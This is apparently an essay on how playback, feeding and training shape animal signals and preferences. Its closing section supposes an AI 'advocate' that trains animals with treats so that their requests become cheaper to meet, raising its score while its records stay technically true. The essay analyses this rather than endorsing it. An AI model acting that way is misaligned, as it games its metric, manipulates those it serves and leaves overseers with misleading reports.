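Appleby and colleagues think young honeyeaters need to interact with an adult, and that too many pupils interfere with this. In the large group, the young birds overwhelmed the tutor and often practised with each other instead. In the small groups, the adult controlled the feeders and had more contact with each young bird. Recordings failed in both large and small groups, which is strong evidence for using live tutors. The evidence that group size matters is weaker, because the large group's tutor also arrived late, when the oldest young birds had gone two and a half months without a tutor.

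We can't easily predict from one species whether a loudspeaker will change another's song. The sparrows copied recordings although live adults were singing all around them, while the honeyeaters didn't copy recordings even when they had no better model. Williams notes that in laboratory studies, young birds learn more, and more accurately, from a crude model that sings when they interact with it than from sound alone. An AI advocate that answered young birds might therefore teach songs more effectively than a loudspeaker would, including songs it was only supposed to listen for.

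While the programme was running, the typical Blue Mountains song almost disappeared from the wild. Males there now sing a "clipped" version with half as many syllables, and the zoo birds are the only remaining source of the full song. The keepers must choose which song to teach. Birds that sing the clipped song might find wild mates more easily at first, because wild females now hear that version. Appleby and colleagues prefer the full song. They suspect that the clipped song arose because the population is too sparse for young males to find good tutors, and that it may make the decline worse. They also say that zoos could hardly retrain their birds every time the wild song changed, because breeding and tutoring take years.

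The last of these reasons is about what is practical for the zoos, though it is fair. The birds' own responses don't settle the matter, partly because zoo-bred females have tended to prefer the songs of zoo-bred males, and it is unclear whether that preference is their own or one the zoos gave them. Released birds already make up a growing share of the wild population. If they breed and pass on the full song, recordings of wild honeyeaters made in ten years will partly reflect the keepers' decision.

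### What playback does to adults and nestlings

Adult birds that have settled on a song still react to recordings, and birdwatchers use this to draw shy species into view. Harris and Haskell (2013) imitated the practice in a reserve in southern Ecuador for *Simulated Birdwatchers' Playback Affects the Behavior of Two Tropical Birds*. They played five minutes of a stranger's song to 24 groups of plain-tailed wrens and 12 groups of rufous antpittas, and compared the next hour with the hour after five minutes of background noise. After the song, the wrens sang more duets and the antpittas sang more of most types of song. *Neighbors affect vocal behavior of tropical wrens* reports a similar result from Costa Rica, where loudspeakers imitated new neighbours for three days. Males of another wren species went from about 120 songs an hour to 172, but the evidence is moderate because the study had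 only 12 males. If an AI advocate played calls and counted how much the birds sang, its count would include the effect of the calls.

The effect did not last when the playback became routine. Harris and Haskell played songs to five of the wren groups once a day for 20 days. The wrens' responses had weakened by the fifth day and were hardly detectable after about the twelfth. One group built a nest about ten metres from the speaker. This looks like habituation, but the daily trials had no comparison group, so a change in the breeding season could have contributed.

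Habituation may have helped the wrens, because they stopped wasting energy on an intruder that did not exist, but it would harm them if they also became slower to drive off real intruders. Harris and Haskell didn't measure survival or breeding, so we can't tell from their data whether the birds were better off. They suggest that habituation explains why some pairs that birdwatchers often target seem to "disappear". Those pairs may still be there but no longer answer. A survey that counted replies to its own recordings would then show a falling population even if the number of birds hadn't changed.

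Playback can also lure animals. Harris and Haskell describe an earlier experiment in which researchers played the song of the black-capped vireo, a scarce North American bird, for six and a half hours a day over three and a half months. Vireos settled in previously empty habitat and bred there successfully. This benefited the species, but the loudspeakers had changed the birds' choice much as the robots changed the cockroaches' choice of shelter. The vireos picked a place that seemed to have neighbours, so their arrival was poor evidence that they liked the vegetation.

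Playback can make a sound meaningful to nestlings. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Nestling birds learn socially to eavesdrop on heterospecific alarm calls*, studied wild Daurian redstarts in a village in northeastern China. These birds nest in cavities, where the chicks can see little of the outside and rely on hearing for warnings. The researchers used the songs of two harmless species that do not occur there in the breeding season. When the chicks were 11 days old, the researchers played each brood one song six times in a day with redstart alarm calls, and the other six times without them.

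Few chicks reacted to either song before one was paired with alarm calls. The day after the pairing, they were more likely to crouch and stop begging when they heard that song, but their response to the other had not changed. The results come from 95 broods. The response was just as strong a day later, when the chicks were 13 days old. Chicks leave the nest at about 14 days, so how much longer it would have lasted is unknown.

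Chicks beg to signal hunger. A trained chick that fell silent at a harmless song presumably wanted food as much as it had a minute earlier, so a single day of playback made begging a less reliable sign of hunger whenever that song was heard. Playback had no such effect in the village, where the birds that naturally sing the song were absent, but an advocate's own sounds could have this effect if they happened to coincide with alarm calls.

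### Dolphins that take food from people

In Shark Bay, Western Australia, a few resident bottlenose dolphins take fish from visitors under official supervision. Early studies found that the calves of fed mothers got less care and died more often than other calves, and in 1994 the managers changed the feeding rules. *Long-term impacts of fish provisioning on the behavior and survival* (Foroughirad and Mann, 2013) examined whether the changes had helped.

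The survival of fed mothers' calves rose from 23.1% (three of 13) before the change to 86.7% (13 of 15) after it. Other conditions in the bay may have changed too, but the improvement is too large to dismiss. The dolphins' behaviour did not recover to the same extent. Across 114 calves, fed mothers still gave less care than others, and their calves spent more time foraging and more time away from them. These results show that managers can prevent most of the deaths while much of the changed behaviour remains. People were still handing out fish, so it is unclear whether the differences would outlast the feeding.

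An advocate for these dolphins could easily have made things worse. A dolphin that comes to the beach for fish expresses a real preference for fish. Software that counted visits in the early 1990s would have correctly reported that the mothers wanted the handouts, but the count would not have measured their interests or those of their calves, most of which were dying at the time. Counting visits would mislead in the same way at Bunbury, where the calves of fed dolphins are also less likely to survive.

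Some dolphins in Sarasota Bay, Florida, learned to get food from people without any official programme. Feeding them is illegal, but they take bait or fish from lines, scavenge what anglers throw away, or approach boats to beg. Sarasota Dolphin Research Program's *New Research Shows Human Activity Can Reshape Dolphin Social Lives* describes a 2025 study, led by Kyra Bankhead of Oregon State University, of a group of dolphins observed from 1995 to 2012. In the early 2000s, severe red tides (blooms of toxic algae) killed many of the fish that the dolphins ate. The share of dolphins that foraged around people rose from 12% before the red tides to 22% during them and 41% afterwards.

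Hunger may explain the first increase, but it is a poorer explanation for the second. The researchers suggest that the habit was spreading from dolphin to dolphin. Dolphins with similar habits did spend more time together, even after the researchers allowed for sex, age and overlapping home ranges. But two dolphins that both follow fishing boats will meet at the boats, which weakens this evidence for copying. Still, the habit did not fade when the shortage ended. Christiansen, McHugh and colleagues, in *Food provisioning increases the risk of injury*, report that it also makes injury more likely. They studied the same bay, where a growing share of the dolphins had learned to associate people with food.

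### When calm animals look unharmed

Lars Bejder, one of the biologists behind the Sarasota injury study, had warned with other colleagues in 2009 against the common mistake of calling animals habituated, and concluding that people do them no harm, because they no longer flee. Habituation happens to an individual over time, so showing it requires following the same individuals through repeated encounters. A single visit shows only how much the animals present will tolerate.

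Suppose 100 dolphins use a bay, and 60 of them are nervous around boats. Tour boats arrive, and the nervous ones leave. A year later, an observer finds 40 relaxed dolphins. The average reaction to a boat has dropped sharply, although no dolphin has learned to tolerate boats and more than half have lost their home. In other cases, nervous animals may stay because they have nowhere better to go, and they may look as calm as animals that have no need to flee.

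The fed dolphins of Shark Bay stayed close to people for years while their calves died at a high rate, so staying close does not show that animals are doing well. An AI advocate would be prone to assuming that it does, because its microphones and cameras record only the animals still within range. As the unhappiest animals left, its reports would become more favourable.

### Did bananas make the Gombe chimpanzees violent?

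The best-known dispute about human influence on wild animals concerns the chimpanzees of Gombe in Tanzania. The primatologist Jane Goodall gave them bananas, which brought them close enough to watch. Early reports from several places had described chimpanzees as peaceful and sociable. But in the 1970s the Gombe community split, and over four years males from one side killed all six males and an adult female on the other, according to Live Science's *Chimpanzees in Uganda are locked in a deadly 'civil war'*. Mongabay's *Tribal violence comes naturally to chimpanzees* (2014) notes that people suspected feeding had caused the killings as soon as Goodall published her account of them in 1979.

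Power (1991), in *The Egalitarians, Human and Chimpanzee*, made the fullest case that the way people fed chimpanzees led them to kill each other. Moore (1992) sets out the argument in *The Egalitarians*, a review of the book. Power thought the harm came from how people rationed the extra food, not from the food itself, which to a chimpanzee resembles a tree full of fruit. At Gombe people kept bananas in boxes, and at Mahale, another site in Tanzania, they handed out sugar cane a piece at a time. Having to wait for a human to let them eat frustrated the chimpanzees and made them aggressive. As aggression became normal around the feeding place, they lost the habit of mixing peacefully with relative strangers. Fewer of them moved between groups, and the groups became closed and hostile, which eventually led to killing.

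If Power was right, Goodall and her colleagues had trained chimpanzees to fight and then mistaken the fighting for chimpanzee nature. That would be signal shaping across a whole society, by people who were trying only to observe it.

Moore thought that the idea deserved serious attention but that Power had argued it badly. Power's evidence of how chimpanzees behave when people leave them alone included a report that males started only about a quarter of the matings in an unfed group in Guinea, but that report rested on about ten matings. Power also left out unfed sites where chimpanzees did fight. In the Taï forest in West Africa, observers had seen 29 territorial fights in 29 months. At Mount Assirik, also in West Africa, wild chimpanzees attacked a group of rehabilitated ones so violently that the rehabilitation programme had to close.

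Wilson and colleagues (2014), in *Lethal aggression in Pan is better explained by adaptive strategies*, compared 18 chimpanzee communities and four communities of bonobos, the chimpanzee's closest relative. They tested whether killing results from people feeding the animals and disturbing their habitat, or evolved because it wins territory, food or mates. They counted 152 killings by chimpanzees, of which observers had seen 58 and inferred or suspected the rest. Two thirds were attacks on other communities, and attackers typically outnumbered the victim by eight to one. Killing rates were unrelated to the measures of human impact. Arizona State University's *Study finds lethal aggression is natural in chimpanzees* adds that nobody had observed bonobos killing each other, whatever the level of human impact.

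Later evidence mostly points the same way. Sandel, He and colleagues (2026), in *Lethal conflict after group fission in wild chimpanzees*, describe a permanent split in the largest known group, at Ngogo in Uganda. According to Science Media Centre Spain's *The largest known group of wild chimpanzees splits up*, the group began to polarise in 2015 and had divided by 2018, after which members of one side killed at least seven males and 17 infants of the other. These events closely resemble those at Gombe, but SciTechDaily points out that nobody had fed the Ngogo chimpanzees. *Female fertility and infant survivorship increase following lethal intergroup aggression* covers earlier attacks by the same chimpanzees on their neighbours. After those attacks they took over more land, their females had more young and more of the young survived, as one would expect if killing benefits the killers. *A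 case of intercommunity lethal aggression by chimpanzees* reports the first such killing observed in a dry-savannah community.

Feeding may still have some effect. *Female Affiliation and Status in Semi-Free-Ranging Chimpanzees* reports more aggression in the observation periods that overlapped with feeding, although caretakers gave each animal its own share. Aggression was most frequent in the first period of the day, so the time of day may also have mattered. Chimpanzee populations also differ. According to *Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees*, killings between groups have stayed rare at Taï, even when more chimpanzees lived there. This variation means that local conditions matter, and at Gombe those conditions included rationed bananas.

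Chimpanzees kill each other even where people don't feed them. It's still possible that the banana boxes made the violence at Gombe start earlier or become worse, though Moore gave this "long odds" even in 1992. A comparison of killing rates across many sites can't rule out an effect at one of them, and there was no otherwise identical, unfed community to compare with Gombe.

The dispute also shows that people can be too quick to blame human influence. If animals with an AI advocate began to fight or fall silent, critics would probably suspect the advocate. Neither the critics nor the advocate's operators could show who was right without a comparable group of animals elsewhere.

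### What lasts after people stop

Few of these studies followed the animals after the contact ended. The best evidence that the effects fade comes from adult animals that had learned to ignore something or had adjusted to current conditions. Williams describes white-crowned sparrows in San Francisco that had long sung over traffic noise. When the city went quiet during the 2020 pandemic shutdown, they soon sang more softly and over a wider range of pitches. But they changed only their delivery, which is easier to alter than a song learned in youth.

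Habituation to playback fades more slowly. Harris and Haskell cite an experiment in Brazil in which songbirds had heard frequent playback for about three weeks. A month later, they still responded less eagerly than birds that had never heard it. A survey team that arrived during that month would have got fewer replies without knowing why.

No one knows whether dolphins would stop begging from people if all the food stopped. The habit should weaken once begging no longer works, a process called extinction. But handouts continued in Shark Bay, and anglers stayed in Sarasota Bay. Even an occasional fish may maintain the habit, and calves raised by a begging mother can learn it before anyone intervenes.

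Signals that animals learn young last the longest. The Kent Island sparrows kept their songs for life and passed some of them on. The zoo honeyeaters' odd song outlasted the birds that first sang it, and returning to better conditions would not have been enough to restore the wild song. The keepers could teach the wild song because two males still knew it. If they had started a few years later, after it had vanished from the wild, they might have had only recordings, from which the young birds learned almost nothing.

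## When animals are taught to answer questions, how much of the answer comes from the teaching?

Unlike with the dolphins of Shark Bay, people in other projects set out to ask animals questions, such as whether a horse wants a blanket, and taught them signals for answering. An AI advocate would probably need signals like these. Because the teachers recorded their methods, we can check how much the teaching contributed to the answers.

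### Teaching horses to ask for a blanket

Most riding horses in Norway wear blankets at some point in the year, although horses tolerate cold well and some people think the blankets do more harm than good. In *Horses can learn to use symbols to communicate their preferences*, Mejdell, Buvik and colleagues (2016) taught 23 horses to choose for themselves by touching a white board with the muzzle. A horizontal bar on the board meant "blanket on", a vertical bar meant "blanket off" and a blank board meant "no change".

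*Researchers Try to Answer the Question To Blanket or Not to Blanket* (Nadeau, 2022) describes the ten steps of the training in detail. In the first four, the horse learned to walk up to a board and touch it. The trainer marked each correct touch with a "Ya!" and then gave the horse thin slices of carrot. After eight firm touches in a row, the trainer began to act on the symbols. A horse wearing a blanket was shown only the "blanket off" board, and when it touched the board, the trainer gave it carrot and immediately removed the blanket. Next, the horse was shown the "blanket on" and "blanket off" boards together and got carrot only for touching the one that made sense. A horse without a blanket, for example, got nothing for touching "blanket off".

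Until the seventh step, earning a carrot did not depend on the weather or the horse's comfort. A horse in a blanket earned one by asking to have it removed, even on a freezing day. In the seventh step, the trainers put a thick blanket on the horse until it was hot, and checked that it touched "blanket off". On another day they kept it outside without a blanket, in rain or cold, until it tensed up and tucked in its tail, and checked that it touched "blanket on". Once the horse had made no mistakes in 12 trials, the trainers introduced the blank board. Touching it always earned a carrot and never changed anything. More heat and cold tests followed.

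Finally, the horse got a free choice between "no change" and the one possible change, and either answer earned a carrot. If it chose "no change", the trainers still went through the motions of blanketing, so both answers led to similar handling. All 23 horses reached the free choice on about day 11 and completed the training within 14 days, at 10 to 15 minutes a day.

Rewarding every answer was probably the most important precaution. The horses touched a board to earn a carrot, but once both boards earned the same carrot, the reward gave them no reason to prefer one. According to Horse Illustrated's *Horses Learn to Communicate Blanket Preferences with Symbols*, the researchers believed this also removed the risk of handlers unconsciously cueing the horses. It does reduce the risk, because a horse gains nothing by guessing what the handler expects. But the handler still knows how cold it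 is, and a horse that has spent ten days earning carrots for "correct" answers may keep looking for hints. Clever Hans, a German horse of the early 20th century, seemed to do arithmetic by picking up cues that people gave without knowing it.

One horse, Blue, shows how the trainers' expectations could shape the answers. He always asked for a change, whether or not he was wearing a blanket. Valley News reports that he seemed to enjoy having blankets put on and taken off, and that the trainers gave him extra heat and cold tests until his choices matched his comfort. This was reasonable, since they wanted to know about temperature and Blue was apparently answering some other question. But his first answers may have been sincere. Like the deaf finches that changed their song to make the lights flicker, he may have enjoyed having an effect. The trainers had decided in advance how a horse that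 understood the boards would answer, and they kept training Blue until he answered that way.

### What the horses chose

In *The effect of weather conditions on the preference in horses*, Mejdell, Jørgensen and colleagues (2019) asked the same horses whether they wanted to wear a blanket in weather from −16 °C to 23 °C. Each horse first spent two hours in its paddock, with or without a blanket according to its owner's routine. A handler then led it to a fence with two boards on it and released it three metres away. After choosing, the horse returned to its paddock for at least an hour, with or without a blanket as it had chosen.

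The researchers ran 124 tests on ten horses that started with a blanket and 231 tests on 18 that started without one. Five horses were in both groups, because their owners stopped using blankets for the autumn.

| Weather | Started with a blanket and kept it | Started without and asked for one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below −10 °C | 80% | 90% |
| Above 20 °C | 0% | 0% |
| No rain or snow | 59% | 43% |
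| Rain | 100% | 85% |
| Snow or sleet | 59% | 75% |
| All tests | 66% | 59% |

The horses clearly were not touching boards at random, and their choices on sunny days suggest they had not merely learned a rule in the cold lessons, such as "touch the horizontal bar when the air is cold". On a cloudy, still day at −1 °C, all four horses tested kept their blankets on. On a sunny, still day at −5 °C, four out of six asked to have theirs taken off. A horse going by air temperature would have done the opposite. These numbers are very small, but Popular Science's *Horses Can Learn To Communicate Specific Needs To People* adds some physical evidence. It describes horses that sought out the trainers, asked for the blanket to come off and turned out to be sweaty underneath.

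So the answers seem to depend on how the horse feels. Even if the trainers taught the horses to label feeling hot or cold rather than to make a request, the difference is small in practice. Each horse took about a dozen tests and lived with the result of each answer, and if it disliked the result, it could have switched boards without losing its carrot.

### The owner's default

The answers also depended on what the horse was wearing when it was asked. Mejdell and colleagues fitted a statistical model to each group. If *P* is the probability that a horse chooses a blanket, *t* the temperature in °C and *v* the wind speed in metres per second, then in cloudy, dry weather the two models come to

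with a blanket: ln(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = 1.03 − 0.171*t* + 0.231*v*

without a blanket: ln(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = −0.47 − 0.207*t* + 0.318*v*

The left-hand side is zero when the horses are evenly split. With no wind, that happens at 6 °C for horses that start with a blanket and at −2 °C for horses that start without one. At 2 °C, halfway between, 66% of the first group would choose a blanket, compared with 29% of the second. At that temperature, most horses would choose to stay as their owner had left them that morning, with or without a blanket.

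Mejdell and colleagues call the difference slight and did not test whether it could be due to chance. If it is real, it could have several causes, with different implications for the horse.

They suggest that horses have a wide range of comfortable temperatures and ask for a change only when they feel too hot or too cold. In mild weather, "no change" would then mean "I'm fine", which is weaker than "I prefer this". They also suggest that horses without blankets get used to the cold. If so, the owner's routine has changed what the horse needs, and the horse's answer accurately reports a want the owner helped create. Habit could have a similar effect without any physical adjustment, if a horse likes to stay as it usually is.

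The training itself may have contributed. "No change" was the one board that had never failed to earn a carrot, so a horse that was unsure had a reason to touch it. But a constant pull towards "no change" should make horses with blankets choose them more often in every kind of weather, and the table shows the reverse in snow and in severe cold. (The tests in those rows took place on different days with different horses, so this isn't conclusive.)

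The two groups also differed from the start, since owners presumably put blankets on the horses they thought needed them. Some horses in the blanket group had clipped coats, and these kept the blanket in 77% of tests, compared with 59% for the rest of that group. No horse in the other group was clipped. The five horses tested both ways would have made the best comparison, but the paper doesn't report their results separately. I suspect clipping and the wide comfort range explain most of the gap, but only testing the same horses from both starting points would settle it.

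Whoever sets the default could exploit the gap without falsifying anything. Suppose a stable wants to save the work of blanketing 40 horses. It turns them all out bare, has its software ask them on a dry, cloudy day at 2 °C, and reports that 71% prefer to go without. A company that sells blankets could run the same test on horses already wearing its blankets and report that two thirds want them. Either answer does little harm that day, because a nearly indifferent horse loses little either way. But if the stable uses the result to justify getting rid of its blankets, horses could be harmed when it rains, because 85% of bare horses ask for a blanket then.

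The boards also gave a horse no way to ask for a thinner blanket, more hay or a roof, and the owner chose which blanket it would get. According to EarthSky, the researchers also cautioned that what a horse chooses may not be right for it, for example if long contact with a blanket gives it skin problems.

### Dogs with buttons

Professional trainers taught the horses using a fixed procedure. Pet dogs that press word buttons mostly learn from their owners, who choose the words, arrange the buttons and decide what happens after each press.

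The dogs that looked to the door when they heard "outside" were in an experiment by Federico Rossano's group. *How do soundboard-trained dogs respond to human button presses?* (Bastos, Evenson and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment, in which researchers tested 30 dogs at home and the owners of another 29 ran a version themselves. On the home visits, stickers hid the labels on the buttons. A researcher pressed one while listening to loud music to avoid hearing the word, then stood still for a minute. The owner sat nearby wearing a sleep mask and headphones. The people who scored the dogs' behaviour from video did not know which button the researcher had pressed.

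After a word such as "play", the odds of a dog doing something directed at its toys were about seven times the average across the three kinds of word (play, outside and food). Words for "outside" raised the odds of behaviour directed at the door by about as much. Words for food had no clear effect, perhaps because the dogs had eaten or did not expect a meal at that hour. The dogs' responses did not detectably differ when a stranger rather than the owner pressed the button, or when the owner spoke the word instead of pressing the button.

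These precautions guard against cueing better than equal carrots do. But the experiment tested whether dogs understand a word that a person plays, not whether a dog that presses "outside" wants to go out, which an advocate would need to know.

In the group's next study, *Soundboard-trained dogs produce non-accidental, non-random and non-imitative two-button combinations*, Bastos, Houghton and colleagues (2024) analysed 194,901 button-pressing events by 152 dogs, which owners had logged over 21 months. The dogs' choice of buttons had little to do with which ones their owners pressed. Some pairs, such as food and play, came up more often than chance would predict, even though every owner had arranged the board differently. This is good evidence that many of the dogs were not pressing buttons by accident or copying their owners.

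The study is weaker evidence about what the dogs wanted. Owners might have rewarded certain pairs of button presses by reacting warmly to them, but the researchers thought it unlikely that owners in so many homes would favour the same pairs. They argued similarly against the possibility that owners logged only the interesting presses. I find neither argument very reassuring, because dog owners have a lot in common and may well be charmed by the same things. The group has started recording some homes continuously on video, which should help.

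Most owners teach by what they call modelling. They press a button, do what it stands for, and repeat this until the dog presses it too. They then respond to every press, even accidental ones. If a dog steps on "outside" and the owner opens the door, the dog is being taught to press "outside". Włodarczyk, Harrison and colleagues (2024), in *Talking Dogs*, point out that this is training, even if owners dislike the word, and that praise works as a reinforcer for such a social animal.

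The choice of buttons affects what a dog appears to want. In the 1880s, the British politician and naturalist John Lubbock taught his terrier Van to fetch cards with words such as "Out", "Bone" and "Water". A dog with such a set tends to pick the one or two cards that bring what it likes best. Modern manuals avoid this by discouraging food rewards in favour of things like play and going out, which don't fill a dog up, and this makes the conversation more varied. But an advocate that counted the presses on a board without food would conclude that the dog cared mainly about walks and games, because the owner had left out the button the dog would have pressed most.

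Longer phrases may also come from the owner. Bunny, a dog with 8.6 million TikTok followers, presses "Beach" when she wants to go to the beach. Her owner, Alexis Devine, writes that she then sometimes models "Bunny Want Beach", or stays silent so that Bunny will add something, and rewards whatever comes next. "Beach" had already told Devine what Bunny wanted, so the extra words satisfy Devine's wish for a sentence and make Bunny sound more like someone who thinks in sentences.

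Włodarczyk and colleagues suggest that owners may be rewarding novelty in general. In experiments by Allen Neuringer and colleagues, pigeons learned to peck in highly varied patterns when they got food only for sequences they had not used recently, though none of the patterns carried a message. Rewarding novelty could explain why some dogs press surprising combinations. It doesn't easily explain why the same pairs recur across many dogs, so dogs may understand a few buttons well, while many of their presses only keep a person's attention.

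### Cows that choose to be milked

Milking robots have given cows a similar choice on a much larger scale. There are about 50,000 of these robots worldwide, according to *Examining feed preference of different pellet formulations* (Carroll, Buse and colleagues, 2023). A cow walks into the robot, which identifies her, checks whether she is due for milking and milks her while she eats. *Robotic milking*, a guide from New Zealand's dairy industry body, DairyNZ, says the system lets cows choose when to be milked and works best when feed motivates them.

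A cow's visit to the milking robot can therefore reflect a wish to be milked, a wish to eat, or both. Prescott, Mottram and Webster (1998), in *Relative motivations of dairy-cows to be milked or fed in a Y-maze*, tried to separate these motives. In two of their experiments, six cows that gave about 34 litres of milk a day and six that gave about 14 could choose five times a day, in a Y-shaped maze, whether to be milked. Other experiments added food. Business Wales, a Welsh government advice service, summarises the research as showing that cows have little motivation to be milked for its own sake and are far keener to come when there is feed. Prescott, Mottram and Webster (2021) call food a robust way of "luring" cows into the robot.

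The farm also limits how far a cow can refuse milking. In *Encouraging Voluntary Visits in Automatic Milking Systems*, Goldsmith explains that farmers call cows "fetch cows" when they do not turn up as expected and someone has to bring them in. A cow that comes back too soon is not milked, because the farm sets a minimum interval between milkings, so she can choose her time only within these limits. The farm has reason to want frequent visits because a milking robot is expensive and more milkings usually mean more milk, as *Temporal Distribution of Milking Events in a Dairy Herd* explains.

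Two recent experiments removed the feed that milking robots offer cows. Schwanke, Brasier and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of dairy cow personality traits on response to extended milking intervals*, gave 31 cows two treatments in turn, for six days each. When the robot offered no feed, the cows visited it 5.2 times a day. When it offered feed but would milk them only every nine hours instead of every six, they visited 7.3 times a day. The cows came more often when they could be milked less often, which suggests that many visits were for the feed. The comparison is imperfect, though, because a cow that the robot turns away may try again, and each attempt counts as a visit.

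Woodrum Setser, McGuire and colleagues (2026), in *Smart milking, smarter cows*, studied 15 cows near the end of their milking period. Farmers normally stop milking a cow some weeks before she calves, often abruptly, which can leave her with a painfully full udder. The researchers removed the feed from the milking robot, stopped fetching the cows and waited to see when each would stop coming. Twelve met the criteria for stopping within 10 to 32 days, 11 of them by staying away for 72 hours. Across all 15, the average gap between visits grew from 9.6 hours at the start to 25.1 hours on the last day of milking, while the daily yield fell from 33 to 17.5 kilograms. Cows came more often on days when they gave more milk.

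The researchers read this as cows managing their own need to be milked, and they may be right. If the cows had come only for the feed, it is a little surprising that they kept coming for weeks. But visits would also become rarer and then end through extinction, the fading of a learned behavior that is no longer rewarded. Both fewer visits and the loss of feed would reduce the milk. With no comparison group that still got feed in the robot, the experiment can't distinguish a cow that no longer needs milking from one that has stopped expecting pellets. Woodrum Setser and colleagues acknowledge that some cows may have kept visiting in the hope of food.

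The robot has also influenced what people think cows are owed. Driessen and Heutinck (2015), in *Cows desiring to be milked?*, interviewed Dutch farmers, attended their meetings and read their web forums. They found that an ideal of individual freedom for cows had emerged alongside the robot. The robot works only if cows come to it by themselves, and this has become a sign that they are well treated. Kramer and Bovenkerk (2024), in *Dairy farming technologies and the agency of cows*, also studied Dutch farms and concluded that the machines secure cows' cooperation by appealing to what the cows want. They also discuss the view that such machines help form those wants.

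Robotic milking gives cows some freedom. A cow with a robot can finish her rest, whereas one in a conventional barn has to get up when the herd goes to the parlour. But if a farm cited 2.5 voluntary milkings per cow per day as evidence that its cows like being milked, the figure would mostly reflect how much they like the pellets they get at the robot.

### What makes a taught answer informative?

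Carrots, pellets and defaults all affect how often an animal gives a particular answer. We therefore learn little from a total, such as the 59% of tests in which horses without blankets asked for one, unless we know how the question was set up. We learn more from how the answers change while the set-up stays the same. In the equations for the two groups of horses, the constants, 1.03 and −0.47, are far apart, so at 2 °C most horses choose a blanket in only one of the groups. But temperature has a similar effect in both, with each degree of cold raising the odds of choosing a blanket by about 19% in one group and 23% in the other.

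The same approach would work elsewhere. How often a dog presses "outside" depends heavily on how its owner taught it, but if it presses twice as often after a day indoors, the increase is evidence about the dog. A cow's visits are better evidence that she wants to be milked if they rise with the amount of milk in her udder while the feed stays constant.

Teachers can also make an animal's answers vary with the weather by rewarding one answer in the cold and another in the heat. It therefore helps to ask in conditions the lessons did not cover, such as sunny winter days for the horses, and to look for evidence that nobody trained, such as sweat under a blanket. Each answer should also earn the same treat and have a result the animal can feel, so that it has a reason to correct a mistake.

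None of this can reveal a want the animal has no signal for. A horse that stood in the rain and wanted to go indoors had only two boards to choose from, and the closest request it could make was for a blanket.

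## Why might an advocate come to train the animals it speaks for?

The trainers who taught horses to touch boards had little to gain from which answer the horses gave. An advocate, or whoever pays for it, may have more at stake, because pasture takes staff time, noisy animals draw complaints, and a herd that asks for what it already has costs little to satisfy.

An advocate could come to train its animals for any of four reasons. Its operator may order it to. The AI may work out that training the animals would help it reach some other goal. The feedback the AI learns from may reward such training, though nobody intended it to. Or buyers may keep the products whose animals seem content and drop the rest, regardless of why the animals seem content.

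### A cow with two buttons

All four rely on the fact that changing what an animal asks for can be easier than providing it. The following cow is an illustration with invented numbers. Once an hour she presses a button for "in" or a button for "out", and an AI advocate makes sure she gets what she asked for. She has learned from experience what each press is worth to her, *V*ᵢₙ and *V*ₒᵤₜ, and her probability of pressing "in" is

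*P*(in) = 1 / (1 + exp(−4(*V*ᵢₙ − *V*ₒᵤₜ)))

She favours the better button but doesn't press it every time. An hour indoors is worth 0.5 to her and an hour outside is worth 1, so she presses "in" 12% of the time.

The advocate now starts to give her a treat worth 1 after every "in" press. Each "in" press now brings her 1.5 in total and moves *V*ᵢₙ a tenth of the way towards 1.5. After seven of these presses, she chooses "in" 52% of the time. After 20, she chooses it 82% of the time, and this approaches 88% with further presses. The first seven take about 30 requests on average, because she rarely presses "in" to begin with. The next 13 take about 19.

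Suppose the advocate scores 1 for each request it meets and loses 0.5 for each hour the cow spends outside, because someone has to watch her there. The treats raise its average score from 0.56 to 0.94, although an hour indoors is no better for the cow than it was before. The advocate met every request before the treats and still does, so its records contain nothing false.

The cow has also gained by her own values, since an hour indoors with a treat is worth more to her than an hour outside without one. But an hour outside with the same treat would have been worth 2 to her. The advocate made the treat depend on her answer, whereas the horses' trainers eventually gave a carrot whichever board the horse chose.

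Giving treats can raise the advocate's average score even if each treat carries a large penalty. If each one takes *c* off the score, the long-run average is 0.94 − 0.88*c*, which is above the original 0.56 as long as *c* is below 0.43.

If the treats are removed and a short-staffed farm refuses every "out" request, the cow stays in whichever button she presses. Pressing "out" then brings her only 0.5, the value of an hour indoors, so *V*ₒᵤₜ falls towards 0.5. She presses "in" 28% of the time after seven refusals, 44% after 20, and eventually half the time. She looks indifferent between the barn and the pasture, but pasture is still worth 1 to her, and she has only learned that both buttons do the same thing.

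With this scoring, the advocate would not choose to refuse her. Refused requests score nothing, so refusing would give it an average that starts at 0.12 and never exceeds 0.50, which is less than it gets by letting her out. Refusing would score higher in the long run only if the penalty for an outdoor hour were more than about 0.57. The refusals are therefore more likely to come from the farm's staff, but the advocate would still report that the cow has no clear preference.

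### Orders and plans

An order to train animals can sound harmless. Farmers already buy collars that teach cattle where to stop, and they put feed in milking robots to bring the cows in. A manager who told an advocate to "keep the door area clear" would be asking for signal shaping, perhaps without realizing it.

*Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (Sparr, 2022) models the deliberate manipulation of people by recommender systems, the software that picks what to show each user. Sparr simulated users whose political beliefs shift with what they see, and trained recommenders with rewards designed to encourage manipulation, including one meant to polarise the users and another to depolarise them. Sparr aimed to show that this is feasible, and does not claim that any company does it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll,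 Foote and colleagues, 2024) notes that steering people towards a chosen result is fairly easy, because the designer only has to reward the system for that result. It is much harder to stop a system from influencing people as a side effect. The same probably holds for animals, since farmers and scientists have long trained them on purpose.

An AI that plans could train animals without such an order. If it were told to meet as many requests as possible at the lowest cost, it might reason that giving animals treats indoors would lead them to make requests that are cheaper to meet. It would need to know something about how animals learn, but any textbook on animal behaviour covers enough.

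Someone who only watched the barn could not easily tell whether the AI was following a plan or a habit it had picked up in training. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes why an agent chose its policy (its rule for what to do in each situation) from whether the best policies would gain from controlling some variable, whatever the agent's reasons. An agent brings about an outcome intentionally only if the outcome helps it achieve its goal. So if the treats stopped affecting what the cow pressed, an AI that gave them for that purpose would have no reason to continue, while one acting out of habit might carry on. If the farmer removed the feeder, a habit that depended on it would end, but an AI with a plan might look for another way to change the cow's answers, such as a slow gate.

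This kind of planning becomes more plausible as the AI becomes more capable, but the other three routes don't require a capable AI.

### Feedback that nobody meant as an order

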